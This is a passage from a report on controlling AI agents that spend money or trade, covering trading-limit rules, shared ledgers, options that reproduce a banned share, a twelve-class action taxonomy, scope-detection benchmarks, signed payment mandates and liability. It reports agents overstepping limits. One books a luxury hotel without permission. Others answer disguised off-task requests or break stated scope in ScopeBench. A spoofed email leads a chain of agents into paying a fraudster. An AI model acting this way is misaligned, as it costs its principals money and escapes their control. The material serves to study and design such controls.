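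The rule lets each firm set its own limits. It already applied to Knight in 2012, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. According to the SEC, their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A firm could make the same mistake with an AI agent by confirming that every cap works without checking which losses the caps would not prevent.

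The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known in the industry as RTS 6. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. The regulation treats pre-trade controls, alerts during trading and post-trade controls as addressing different risks. Its chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* sets out the detailed requirements, most of which restrict one of the terms in the loss bound.

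Before sending an order to the market, the firm must check it against a permitted price range, a maximum value and a maximum volume. It must also limit the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch a strategy off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it, so the limits include outstanding orders, which Knight's position limits did not.

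RTS 6 also includes requirements meant to help firms halt trading faster. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must be able to calculate its exposure in real time. The firm must also have a "kill functionality", which immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says in its guidance that a single decision should be enough to withdraw every order or any subset of them.

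A kill function does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would have stopped its waiting orders but still held $6.65 billion of positions, and someone would have had to decide what to do with them.

### Recent findings by supervisors

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), adds that the regulator required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

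ESMA and national supervisors carried out a review in 2024, following a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. It found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their implementation and governance varied and were "not always robust". In response, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives more specific guidance than the regulation. It distinguishes a hard block, which a trader cannot override alone, from a soft block, which warns the trader and can be overridden. Traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

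ESMA also says that firms should check the size of the parent order as well as each child order. They should then check the running total of the child orders against the parent order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Checking the running total could have stopped Power Peg.

The briefing covers AI in little detail. Some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional trading software acts on, often with no person involved. ESMA wants firms to set their limits with the full range of signals such a system might produce in mind. The rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if an algorithm has chosen the price, timing or quantity. An EU investment firm that ran the share-execution agent would therefore need all these controls even if a person approved every order.

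The FCA's review creates no new requirements, and ESMA's briefing is not binding. The existing rules apply to trading in financial instruments, so they don't cover the pump manufacturer's purchases, and any similar checks it builds would be voluntary.

### When small transactions add up

An agent can respect every limit on its transactions and still produce a result that its principal would have forbidden. If the workshop agent spends its $2,000 on gaskets every working day, it will spend about $500,000 on them in a year. If the manufacturer runs 20 such agents, each with its own budget, they can spend $40,000 a day. The share-execution agent is allowed to trade a total of €2 million a day through three brokers, but if each broker enforces that limit separately, the agent can trade €6 million.

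Different kinds of action can add up, just as amounts can. In their draft, Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. Together, the agents can do something that none of them has permission to do alone. Hsu and colleagues propose recording what the whole system can do and testing it as a whole.

A shared ledger can enforce limits on total amounts. Every agent has to reserve money from the ledger before it places an order, and the ledger rejects any reservation that would break a limit. If two agents only check the balance, both may see the same last $500 and spend it. The ledger can keep totals across agents and accounts by day, month and year, and show the firm's exposure to each counterparty. Rule 15c3-5 requires something similar of brokers, but a broker sees only the orders that pass through it,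 so the fund manager has to add up the orders across all three brokers itself.

This deals with most of the objection, but it has drawbacks. Every order has to wait for the ledger, which matters little when buying gaskets but a great deal for an agent that trades in milliseconds. If the ledger fails, the firm must either stop all its agents or let them run without a shared limit. A faulty agent may also use up the shared limit, so that a necessary order from a working agent fails. Giving each agent a fixed share of the total avoids this, but some shares will sit unused while other agents run short.

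The firm also has to know which orders belong together. Knight's staff could not quickly find the source of the positions in the overloaded account because the account collected positions from several places. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order it sends to a trading venue, and an industrial firm would need the same records for its purchasing agents. Even with perfect records, the ledger totals only the quantities the firm has chosen to track. A monthly spending limit would let the workshop agent buy ten years' supply of gaskets if they were cheap enough, unless the firm also limited the quantity. The ledger also excludes orders from other firms' agents, although the agents' combined trading can move the price that all the firms pay.

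## Limits on assets, products and kinds of task

Software can enforce a spending cap by comparing two numbers, but to enforce a limit on what an agent may buy or what kind of work it may do, the software must first classify each action. If it misclassifies a forbidden action as permitted, the agent can carry it out.

### Instrument lists

An instrument list is an allowlist of securities, each identified by a code such as an ISIN. Before sending an order to a broker, the software looks up the security's code and refuses the order if the code isn't on the list. The share-execution agent's list would have an entry for each company in its index. Someone has to update the list when a company merges or leaves the index, but the check itself involves no judgement.

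Some firms use a list of banned securities instead of a list of permitted ones. A ban list is easier to write, but it allows everything that nobody thought to ban, including products launched after the list was written. Rules about whole classes, such as "no tobacco companies", need a table that assigns every security to a class. Someone then has to decide, for example, whether a supermarket that earns 6% of its revenue from cigarettes counts as a tobacco company.

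Goods are harder to classify than securities because suppliers describe their products in their own words. The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent is allowed to buy fasteners, but a supplier might list a €900 torque wrench under fasteners. The manufacturer can list permitted part numbers instead of categories, but then somebody has to add every new part by hand.

### How two options can replace a banned share

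Suppose the fund manager has another agent, which trades options to protect clients' portfolios. One client forbids any investment in a certain oil company, so the manager puts the company's shares on the agent's ban list. Options on those shares have their own codes, which are not on the list.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike K. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at the strike. The agent buys a call and sells a put on the oil company's shares, both with the same strike and expiry date. Let S be the share price at expiry.

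- If S is above K, the agent uses the call and gains S − K. Nobody uses the put.
- If S is below K, the call is worthless, but the holder of the put makes the agent pay K for a share worth S. The agent loses K − S.

In both cases the agent's total is

max(S − K, 0) − max(K − S, 0) = S − K

A forward contract, which is an agreement to buy the share at price K on that date, pays exactly the same. With a strike of €50, the amounts per share are:

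| Share price at expiry | Bought call | Sold put | Total | Forward at €50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | €0 | −€20 | −€20 | −€20 |
| €50 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| €70 | +€20 | €0 | +€20 | +€20 |

The two options therefore have a predictable price. An investor who buys the share today for S₀ and borrows the present value of K, written PV(K), also ends up with S − K. If the two packages had different prices, traders could buy the cheaper one, sell the dearer one and make a certain profit. So if C is the price of the call and P the price of the put,

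C − P = S₀ − PV(K)

This equation, known as put-call parity, holds exactly if the share pays no dividend before expiry and the options can be exercised only on the expiry date. If the share price and the strike are both €50 and interest over the period is 1%, the call costs about €0.50 more than the put. For about €500, the agent can take on the gains and losses of 1,000 shares worth €50,000. If the price then falls to €30, the client loses about €20,000 on a company it had forbidden, although every order passed the check. The agent might choose the options because they tie up little cash, without trying to evade the ban.

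Banning all derivatives would block this route but not others. The agent could buy shares in a holding company that owns most of the oil company, or in a fund that tracks an index containing the oil company's shares. Similarly, a manufacturer that forbids its agent to buy copper is still exposed to the price of copper if the agent signs a contract for electric motors whose price is tied to a copper index.

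### Limits on risk factors

The manager therefore needs a limit on risk factors as well as on names. A risk factor is a quantity whose changes alter the value of what the principal holds, such as a share price, an interest rate or the price of copper. The exposure to factor k is

E_k = Σ q_i × ∂V_i/∂f_k

where q_i is the number of units of instrument i (negative if the agent has sold it), and ∂V_i/∂f_k is how much the value of one unit changes when the factor rises by one. Suppose that when the oil share rises by €1, the call gains €0.55 and the put loses €0.45. An agent that has bought 1,000 calls and sold 1,000 puts has an exposure of 1,000 × 0.55 + (−1,000) × (−0.45) = 1,000 shares. With a limit of zero on this factor, the software would refuse whichever option order came first.

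The formula is accurate only for small price changes. If the agent sells 1,000 puts with a strike of €25 while the share is at €50, the price of each put might change by only €0.01 for every €1 change in the share price, so the software counts the position as ten shares. If the share falls to €10, the puts cost the client €15,000, whereas ten shares would have lost €400. The software should also recalculate the value of every position under large price moves and limit the largest loss.

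A limit on risk factors is less certain than a list of names because it depends on a pricing model. The principal also has to set a tolerance, since a limit of zero exposure to an oil company, for example, would rule out every index fund that holds a little of its stock. A list is still useful for excluding products that the firm has no model for, and for enforcing bans on ownership itself, such as when a client doesn't want to appear on the company's shareholder register.

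### Twelve classes of action

Tasks need a classification too. In the MLCommons draft, Hsu and colleagues sort all agent actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard each is to undo.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policies | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email or a report for someone to send | Fully reversible |
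| A4 Recommend or route | Propose an outcome, escalate a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add case notes, update customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partly reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partly reversible |
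| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer, settle a trade | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit a return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent, pass on credentials | Adds to what the agent can do |

The order is not strict. An email to a customer (A7) is harder to undo than a block on a card (A8), which a bank can lift. The last two classes come at the end because they can extend the agent's own reach. Even A1 is not always safe, since an agent that reads medical claims can do harm if the data leaks. Hsu and colleagues record data sensitivity separately and exclude data theft through security flaws from the scheme.

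The classes are meant for banks, and the running examples don't fit them neatly. A purchase order is a message to a supplier (A7), but it also creates a debt. If the supplier allows cancellation, A8 seems right. An order to buy shares might also belong in A8 until someone fills it, but after that the agent can only sell the shares at whatever price the market offers. Hsu and colleagues expect such boundary cases to take up committee time.

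The prohibited set, A⁻, guides testers and readers, and it can also remove part of a broad class of actions that the permitted set, A⁺, allows. In one of the draft's examples, a programming agent may read (A1) and may open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a person reviews. Its prohibited actions include merging code, deploying it and reading secrets such as passwords. Reading a password belongs to the permitted class A1, so only the prohibited set rules it out.

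### Composite actions

A composite action is a series of permitted steps that add up to something forbidden. The pair of options is an example with a single agent. Composite actions are harder to notice when several agents each carry out one step.

Suppose the pump manufacturer has three agents in its accounts department. The first may update supplier records, the second may match invoices to orders and prepare payments, and the third may pay approved suppliers up to €20,000. None of them may pay a stranger. A fraudster then emails the company, claiming that an approved supplier has changed banks, and attaches an invoice that copies a real order for €18,000. The first agent updates the account number, the second prepares the payment and the third sends the money to the fraudster, each acting within its permitted set.

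To find the problem, the manufacturer has to trace how the agents depend on one another. Combining the three permitted sets would not reveal it, because none of them contains "pay a stranger". For each item of data, the manufacturer can record which agents can change it and which act on it, then look for a path from something an outsider can influence to a prohibited result. Here the path runs through the account number, and the manufacturer can break it by having a person phone the supplier before any change of bank details takes effect.

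An organisation can only search for such paths internally. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. The manufacturer can't inspect the permissions of a supplier's sales agent, even if that agent is part of the path.

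### Whether a model recognises a request outside its task

Many requests reach an agent in ordinary language, so it would help if the model could tell which ones fall outside its task. Lei, Gumma and colleagues tested whether models can do this in *OffTopicEval* (September 2025). They wrote instructions for 21 agents, including a banking helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each set of instructions described the agent's role, what it may and must not do, how to resist manipulation, and what to reply to a request outside its scope.

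Each agent received three kinds of request:

- **Permitted requests.** ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 questions for each agent, and three people checked that they were within its scope.
- **Plain forbidden requests.** All the agents received the same 3,351 exam questions on subjects unrelated to their work.
- **Disguised forbidden requests.** A Llama model rewrote the exam questions to look like part of each agent's job while still asking for the same answer. A maths problem might reach the medical scheduler as a question about arranging appointments.

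Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. The table shows some of their results in English.

| Model (September 2025) | Permitted requests accepted | Plain forbidden requests refused | Disguised forbidden requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
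| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Most of these models detected a plainly irrelevant question, but only two reliably detected a disguised one. A failure also made later failures more likely. After Llama-3.3 answered a disguised question while acting as the human-resources helper, its refusal rate for undisguised forbidden questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%.

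Prompting helped some models a great deal. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each request telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised requests and still accepted 98.3% of permitted ones, while GPT-5's refusal rate rose only to 73.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised requests but accepted only 56.6% of permitted ones, making it too cautious to be useful. Another prompt, which asked the model to reduce the request to its simplest form before answering, raised GPT-5's refusal rate to 74.5% and Llama-3.3's only to 37.1%.

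The agents in this test only answered questions and had no tools. A scheduling agent that solves a maths problem does little harm, so the scores measure whether a model detects requests outside its assigned task, and are only indirect evidence of whether it would spend money outside that task.

### Detection from a model's internal activations

A separate detector could check each request instead of relying on the agent's reply. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, May 2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. At each layer of the model, the detector removes features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest.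 It learns from permitted texts which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and gives a new text a high score if its sequence of features is unusual.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-scope text scores higher than a random permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On two small models, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the detector scored between 0.92 and 0.99 when the out-of-scope texts came from quite different collections. A simpler method, which compares the original model with a copy trained on permitted texts, scored above 0.99 on the same task. The new detector was better than this method at telling apart news topics such as business and sport.

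The method did worst on CLINC150, a collection of short requests covering 150 specific purposes, with scores of 0.74 on the smaller model and 0.84 on the larger. To catch 95% of out-of-scope requests on the smaller model, it would also have had to flag 83% of permitted ones. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for such fine distinctions. An economic agent needs to make them, since a request for a quote and an offer to sign a contract may use nearly the same words. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a closed model usually lacks.

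### Newer tests

More recent tests use tools and newer models. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and decline or ask a question on the other, for example because a necessary tool is missing. A model had to handle both versions correctly to earn credit, so one that always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Some agents raised a problem only after acting. For example, they cancelled a flight and then reported that they could not rebook it.

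Recognising a limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks whose goals they could reach only by breaking the stated scope. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. The test is deliberately severe, and Caldwell and colleagues expect fewer violations where a permitted route exists. Still, a purchasing agent could face similar pressure if a factory needs bearings by Friday and none of its approved suppliers has any.

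Clearly written limits seem to help detectors identify requests outside an agent's scope. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with and without a structured profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibitions, using 887 artificial requests to 35 agents. The profile raised the F1 score for out-of-scope requests from 8% to 76%. F1 is high only if a detector catches most of these requests and seldom raises a false alarm. In some cases the agent's ordinary configuration omitted limits set by company policy, which may explain part of the improvement.

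### Removing the tool

Instead of relying on an agent to recognize forbidden tasks, a deployer can remove the tools those tasks require, which the draft's catalogue of controls calls "no-tool-available design". An agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, however someone words the request. Recognition offers no such guarantee. Claude Opus 4.1's refusal rate of 95.2% in 2025 was among the best, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 disguised requests would have about a 62% chance of getting at least one accepted.

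Removal works only if no other tool can do the same job. An agent with a web browser and the company's banking password can still make payments. Removal is also impossible when a permitted task needs the same tool as a forbidden one:

| Permitted task | Forbidden task | Shared tool | What software could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a supplier for a quote | Agree to a two-year contract | Email | Very little in free text |
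| Correct a supplier's delivery address | Change its bank account | Supplier database | Which field the agent is changing |
| Carry out a portfolio manager's order | Buy the same shares on the agent's own initiative | Order system | Whether a matching order exists |
| Buy steel for next month's pumps | Buy steel to resell at a profit | Purchasing system | Whether the quantity fits the production plan |

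Often the firm can divide the shared tool into narrower ones. The manufacturer could replace email with a form that has fields for the part, quantity and delivery date, and let ordinary software write the message. Agents that run small shops have accepted odd and even unlawful contracts, and the form would keep this agent from agreeing to any contract by email. But the agent also couldn't answer a supplier who asks whether a different grade of steel would do.

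Narrower tools do not help when the two tasks differ only in their purpose. The steel order for resale may have the same supplier, quantity and price as the order for pumps. Copty and colleagues point out that an authorised use of a tool can still serve a purpose the principal never intended. The production plan helps because the software can compare the order with it. Without such a record, the firm has to rely on the agent's own judgement, on people who review orders later, and on a cap low enough to keep mistakes affordable.

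## Limits on whom the agent may deal with

The pump manufacturer's agent can order a permitted part at a permitted price and still lose the money if the seller never ships the part or the payment goes to a thief. The manufacturer therefore also needs to limit whom the agent may deal with. Software can easily enforce such limits once the counterparty's identity is established, but establishing it is often hard.

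### Four ways to restrict counterparties

The purchasing agent already has an allowlist of 60 suppliers. Before adding another, an employee has to confirm that the company exists, find out who owns it and which bank account it uses, and check whether its goods meet the specification. Someone also has to remove suppliers that close or decline.

A denylist names the counterparties that the agent must avoid and permits all others. Sanctions lists, such as the US Treasury's, are the most important kind because firms must obey them whatever other limits they choose. Names can be spelled in several ways, so screening software looks for near matches. Loose matching holds up honest suppliers, while strict matching misses people on the list, as the Vietnamese bank's agent did when it lost the diacritics. Under US rules, a company also counts as sanctioned if sanctioned people together own at least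 half of it. A bearings trader with two sanctioned owners who hold 30% each is therefore off limits, even though its own name appears on no list. The lists change, so the software has to screen before every payment and not only when a supplier joins.

An attribute rule admits any counterparty that meets stated conditions. The manufacturer might accept any supplier with a verified company registration, a good credit score, an address in the EU and two years of trading history. The firm needs a reliable source for each attribute. Software can look up a registration, but a credit score is an estimate, often based on year-old accounts. The credit requirement is therefore a condition limit, and a supplier can stop meeting it while the agent has orders open.

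An exposure limit caps what the principal would lose if one counterparty failed. For supplier j, the exposure is roughly

E_j = max(R_j − O_j, 0)

where R_j is what it would cost to buy the undelivered goods elsewhere and O_j is what the firm still owes for them. Suppose the agent has ordered €42,000 of bearings from one supplier in three orders, has paid a €12,000 deposit and will owe €30,000 on delivery. Other suppliers now charge €47,000. If the supplier fails, the manufacturer loses the deposit and pays €5,000 more for its bearings, so its exposure is €17,000. If it had paid no deposit and prices had not moved, its exposure would be zero, so paying on delivery can achieve much of what an exposure limit does. (The formula leaves out the cost of a stopped production line.)

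### Clearing houses and platforms

A clearing house makes it less important to know who is on the other side of a trade. After two parties trade, it becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so neither depends on the other's solvency. It collects collateral from its members, who also pay into a fund that covers defaults. The fund manager's execution agent therefore doesn't need to know who sold it a share. The agent is still exposed to its three brokers, and they are exposed to the clearing house, so the risk remains but is more concentrated.

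Clearing houses handle standard contracts because they must be able to value and replace a failed member's positions quickly. They couldn't do that with a half-finished order of custom seals. The nearest equivalent for the pump manufacturer is an online marketplace that vets sellers and holds each payment until the goods arrive. But a marketplace usually promises a refund, not delivery of the bearings by Friday, and the manufacturer has to trust its vetting.

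### A new supplier and a changed bank account

Suppose a firm the manufacturer has never dealt with offers bearings for 8% less than anyone on the list. In the same week, someone sends an email like the one in the earlier fraud example, asking for a payment of €18,000 to a known supplier's new account for goods that have already arrived.

| Restriction | New supplier | Known supplier's new account |
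|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of names | Refuses it | Pays the new account |
| Allowlist of names and accounts | Refuses it | Holds the payment until an employee confirms the change |
| Denylist | Accepts it unless a name or owner matches | Pays the new account unless the account is on the list |
| Attribute rule | Accepts it if it meets every condition | Pays, unless the rule covers the age or owner of the account |
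| Exposure limit | Accepts orders up to the limit | Pays, because the goods have arrived and exposure is zero |
| Marketplace that holds payments | Accepts it if it is a member | Ignores the email, because the agent pays the marketplace |

If the email is fraudulent, the exposure limit doesn't protect the manufacturer, because the limit is based on what the manufacturer would lose if the real supplier failed. The manufacturer would pay the thief €18,000 and still owe the supplier the same amount.

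An allowlist entry should therefore include a registration number and a bank account as well as a name. An employee who phones to confirm a change should use a number already on file. Banks in Britain and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the account holder's before a transfer. This check stops crude versions of the fraud, but a thief can register a company with a similar name.

### Names, owners and multiple identities

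A fraudster can buy a small supplier on the allowlist and keep its name, registration number, bank account and clean record. The allowlist entry is then based on checks of the previous owners, so the manufacturer has to recheck ownership from time to time.

One person can also appear under many names. If the manufacturer lets each new supplier owe it up to €5,000 of goods, someone who registers ten companies can take €50,000. A seller on a denylist can return under a new name. An attribute rule is only as strong as the attribute that is hardest to fake. An email address is free, but two years of real trading with other customers takes time and money. Allowlists resist this best, because an employee has to approve each new identity.

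The other side may also be software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes chains of delegation in which a firm's agent relies on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and perhaps other agents. Someone then has to establish whether every step stayed within the principal's mandate. In regulated finance, a firm has to open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks before its agent can act as a counterparty. On public blockchains a wallet is enough, so Gong expects agents to trade with each other there first. A firm whose agent deals with an anonymous wallet may have nobody to sue, whereas a supplier on the manufacturer's list is at least a legal person.

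### How a signed mandate works

Shops and banks have the reverse problem of finding out whether an agent has permission to spend someone's money. Payment companies are trying to solve it with digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. In the documentation's example, a user wants a pair of limited-edition trainers from a particular shop for at most $200, and the agent buys them while the user is away:

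1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable item and shop, and the other lists the permitted payee and the maximum of $200. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the user the terms and obtains a signed approval.
3. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the shop sends back a signed checkout with the item, price and terms.
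4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents, so neither mandate fits any other purchase.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the user's limits. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout and takes the money.
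7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If the user is absent and the shop isn't sure what they want, the shop can require them to come back and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

Ordinary code has to perform every check, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include permitted payees, an amount range, a total budget and a range of dates. The list of permitted payees travels with the payment, so the wallet can enforce it. However, each entry contains only an identifier, a name and an optional website, so someone else has to make sure the name is matched to the right bank account. The specification defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A wallet that confused dollars with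 cents would set the cap 100 times too high or too low.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses a similar chain of signatures. According to the Legal Context Protocol's website, the card issuer signs a credential that ties the user to a card and lasts about a year. The user then signs limits that last up to 30 days if the agent will act alone. For each action, the agent signs a record that lasts about five minutes. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, announced that it would draw on both schemes to develop common specifications.

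### How a shop recognises a registered agent

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The web-security company Cloudflare worked on the design with both card networks, and its employees Lohe and Allen explain it in *Securing agentic commerce*.

The developer registers the agent with Visa or Mastercard, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs each request it sends to a shop's website. The signature comes with a start and end time, a tag for browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is a value used only once. Cloudflare fetches the key from the directory and confirms that the request has not expired. It rejects any request whose nonce it has seen recently, which stops an attacker from resending an old request. It then checks the tag and verifies the signature. The shop can then, for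 example, let registered agents browse while blocking other automated traffic.

### What the signatures prove

A valid AP2 chain proves that someone with the right key approved certain limits and that the purchase satisfies them. The signer may not be the user, because AP2 also accepts signatures from trusted agent providers, and the sample mandate for the trainers appears to carry a provider's key. If a provider signs, the main evidence in a dispute over what the user agreed to would come from a company with an interest in the outcome.

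A signature also does not show how well the agent understood its task. AP2 does not cover this, delegation between agents, or the handling of disputes. According to the description of Verifiable Intent on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, machines can enforce quantitative limits, while descriptive fields only provide context. For example, software can enforce a limit of "at most $200" but not a request for something "comfortable".

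Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops that a valid signature shows a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. "Trustworthy" here means that Visa has approved the agent. An approved agent that has read malicious instructions on a web page will still produce valid signatures. The signature check also gives the agent no evidence that the shop is real.

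Even so, mandates can prevent some mistakes. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* recounts how Ilan Zerbib, who founded an agent company, asked his own agent to help find a hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury hotel without permission. If the agent had needed a signed mandate to pay and Zerbib had not signed one, the payment would have failed. Signatures are less useful against an attacker who acts before the mandate is signed. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* raises the case of a company whose purchasing agent receives altered instructions before it pays. The checks would expose a purchase outside the mandate's limits if someone altered the instructions after an employee signed it, but if the alteration came first, the employee may have signed the attacker's limits.

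### Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority

Under agency law, a principal can be bound both by the actual authority it has granted an agent and by apparent authority, which is what its conduct leads another party reasonably to believe it has granted. Suppose the manufacturer has a private cap of €20,000 per order but has paid a supplier for larger orders without complaint. If a faulty check lets the agent order €30,000 of bearings, the supplier can argue that it had no reason to doubt the order. That argument would be weaker if the supplier had seen a mandate stating the cap. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal, but software can't, so the manufacturer would have to seek compensation from the vendor.

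How these ideas apply to a payment in the United States depends on the payment method. The table follows a lawyers' summary on Mondaq.

| US rule | What it covers | If the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumers' accounts | The law presumes that the consumer authorised the payment if they gave the agent their credentials |
| Regulation Z | Consumer credit cards | Actual, implied or apparent authority makes the payment valid, but the consumer can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
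| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Commercial payment orders and wire transfers | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The classification matters because the limits on a consumer's losses apply only to unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts these limits at typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. In a credit card dispute over the goods, the merchant usually bears the loss. The manufacturer's American workshop would have the least protection. If its agent wired money to a thief and the bank had followed the agreed procedure, the workshop would generally bear the loss, even if nobody had authorised the payment.

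The lawyers on Mondaq regard the legal position between a customer and a bank as largely settled, but what the agent's provider owes its user remains open. They give the example of an agent that books a flight within every stated limit, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could claim that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records, but complying does not protect them from such claims.

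Proposals differ on who should bear these losses. According to Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, Nirav Kamdar, thinks the customer could be responsible for a badly specified mandate and the regulated company for an agent that breaks a clear one. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney put the loss on AI providers whose software exceeds its instructions. Either rule would give a principal a reason to write down its limits precisely.

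European law comes close to recognising an allowlist. Payers normally have to authenticate with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone, and know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points to an exemption for "trusted beneficiaries", which lets customers list merchants and then pay them without authenticating again. An agent could use this exemption to pay only the listed merchants. Under the EU rule, the customer has to authenticate to create or change the list, so an agent should not be able to extend its own permissions. But the exemption was written for people, and there is no specific guidance on who is liable if an agent pays the wrong merchant.

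### Banks and shops that refuse agents

Counterparties can also refuse to deal with agents. American card issuers are split on whether to allow them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried in November 2026. JPMorgan Chase, the largest by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that use its customers' card details. Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup let agents use their cards if the customer allows it.

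The four banks differ mainly over cards, since all of them have restricted agents' access to consumers' deposit accounts. They cite the safety of personal information, but they may also have a commercial motive, because analysts fear that agents will move customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) also reports that the broker Charles Schwab blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week.

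Even issuers that allow agents have concerns. On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for agents in commerce. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the six banks want customers and merchants to have choice and control over payments. The banks also warn that criminals may impersonate agents or merchants, and that it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. Some payment executives told the *Journal* that they already see more returns and fraud from agents' purchases, including orders from fake shops that never deliver.

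JPMorgan's approach may be hard to sustain. Executives at other large banks told the *Journal* that spotting and blocking every agent is close to impossible. Mint also describes a workaround by the payments company Stripe, which issues a one-time virtual card for the exact price and then charges the customer's own card, which can be one from JPMorgan's Chase. Merchants complain that they pay higher fees on these cards. The regulator of US national banks has placed autonomous payment agents in its highest risk tier.

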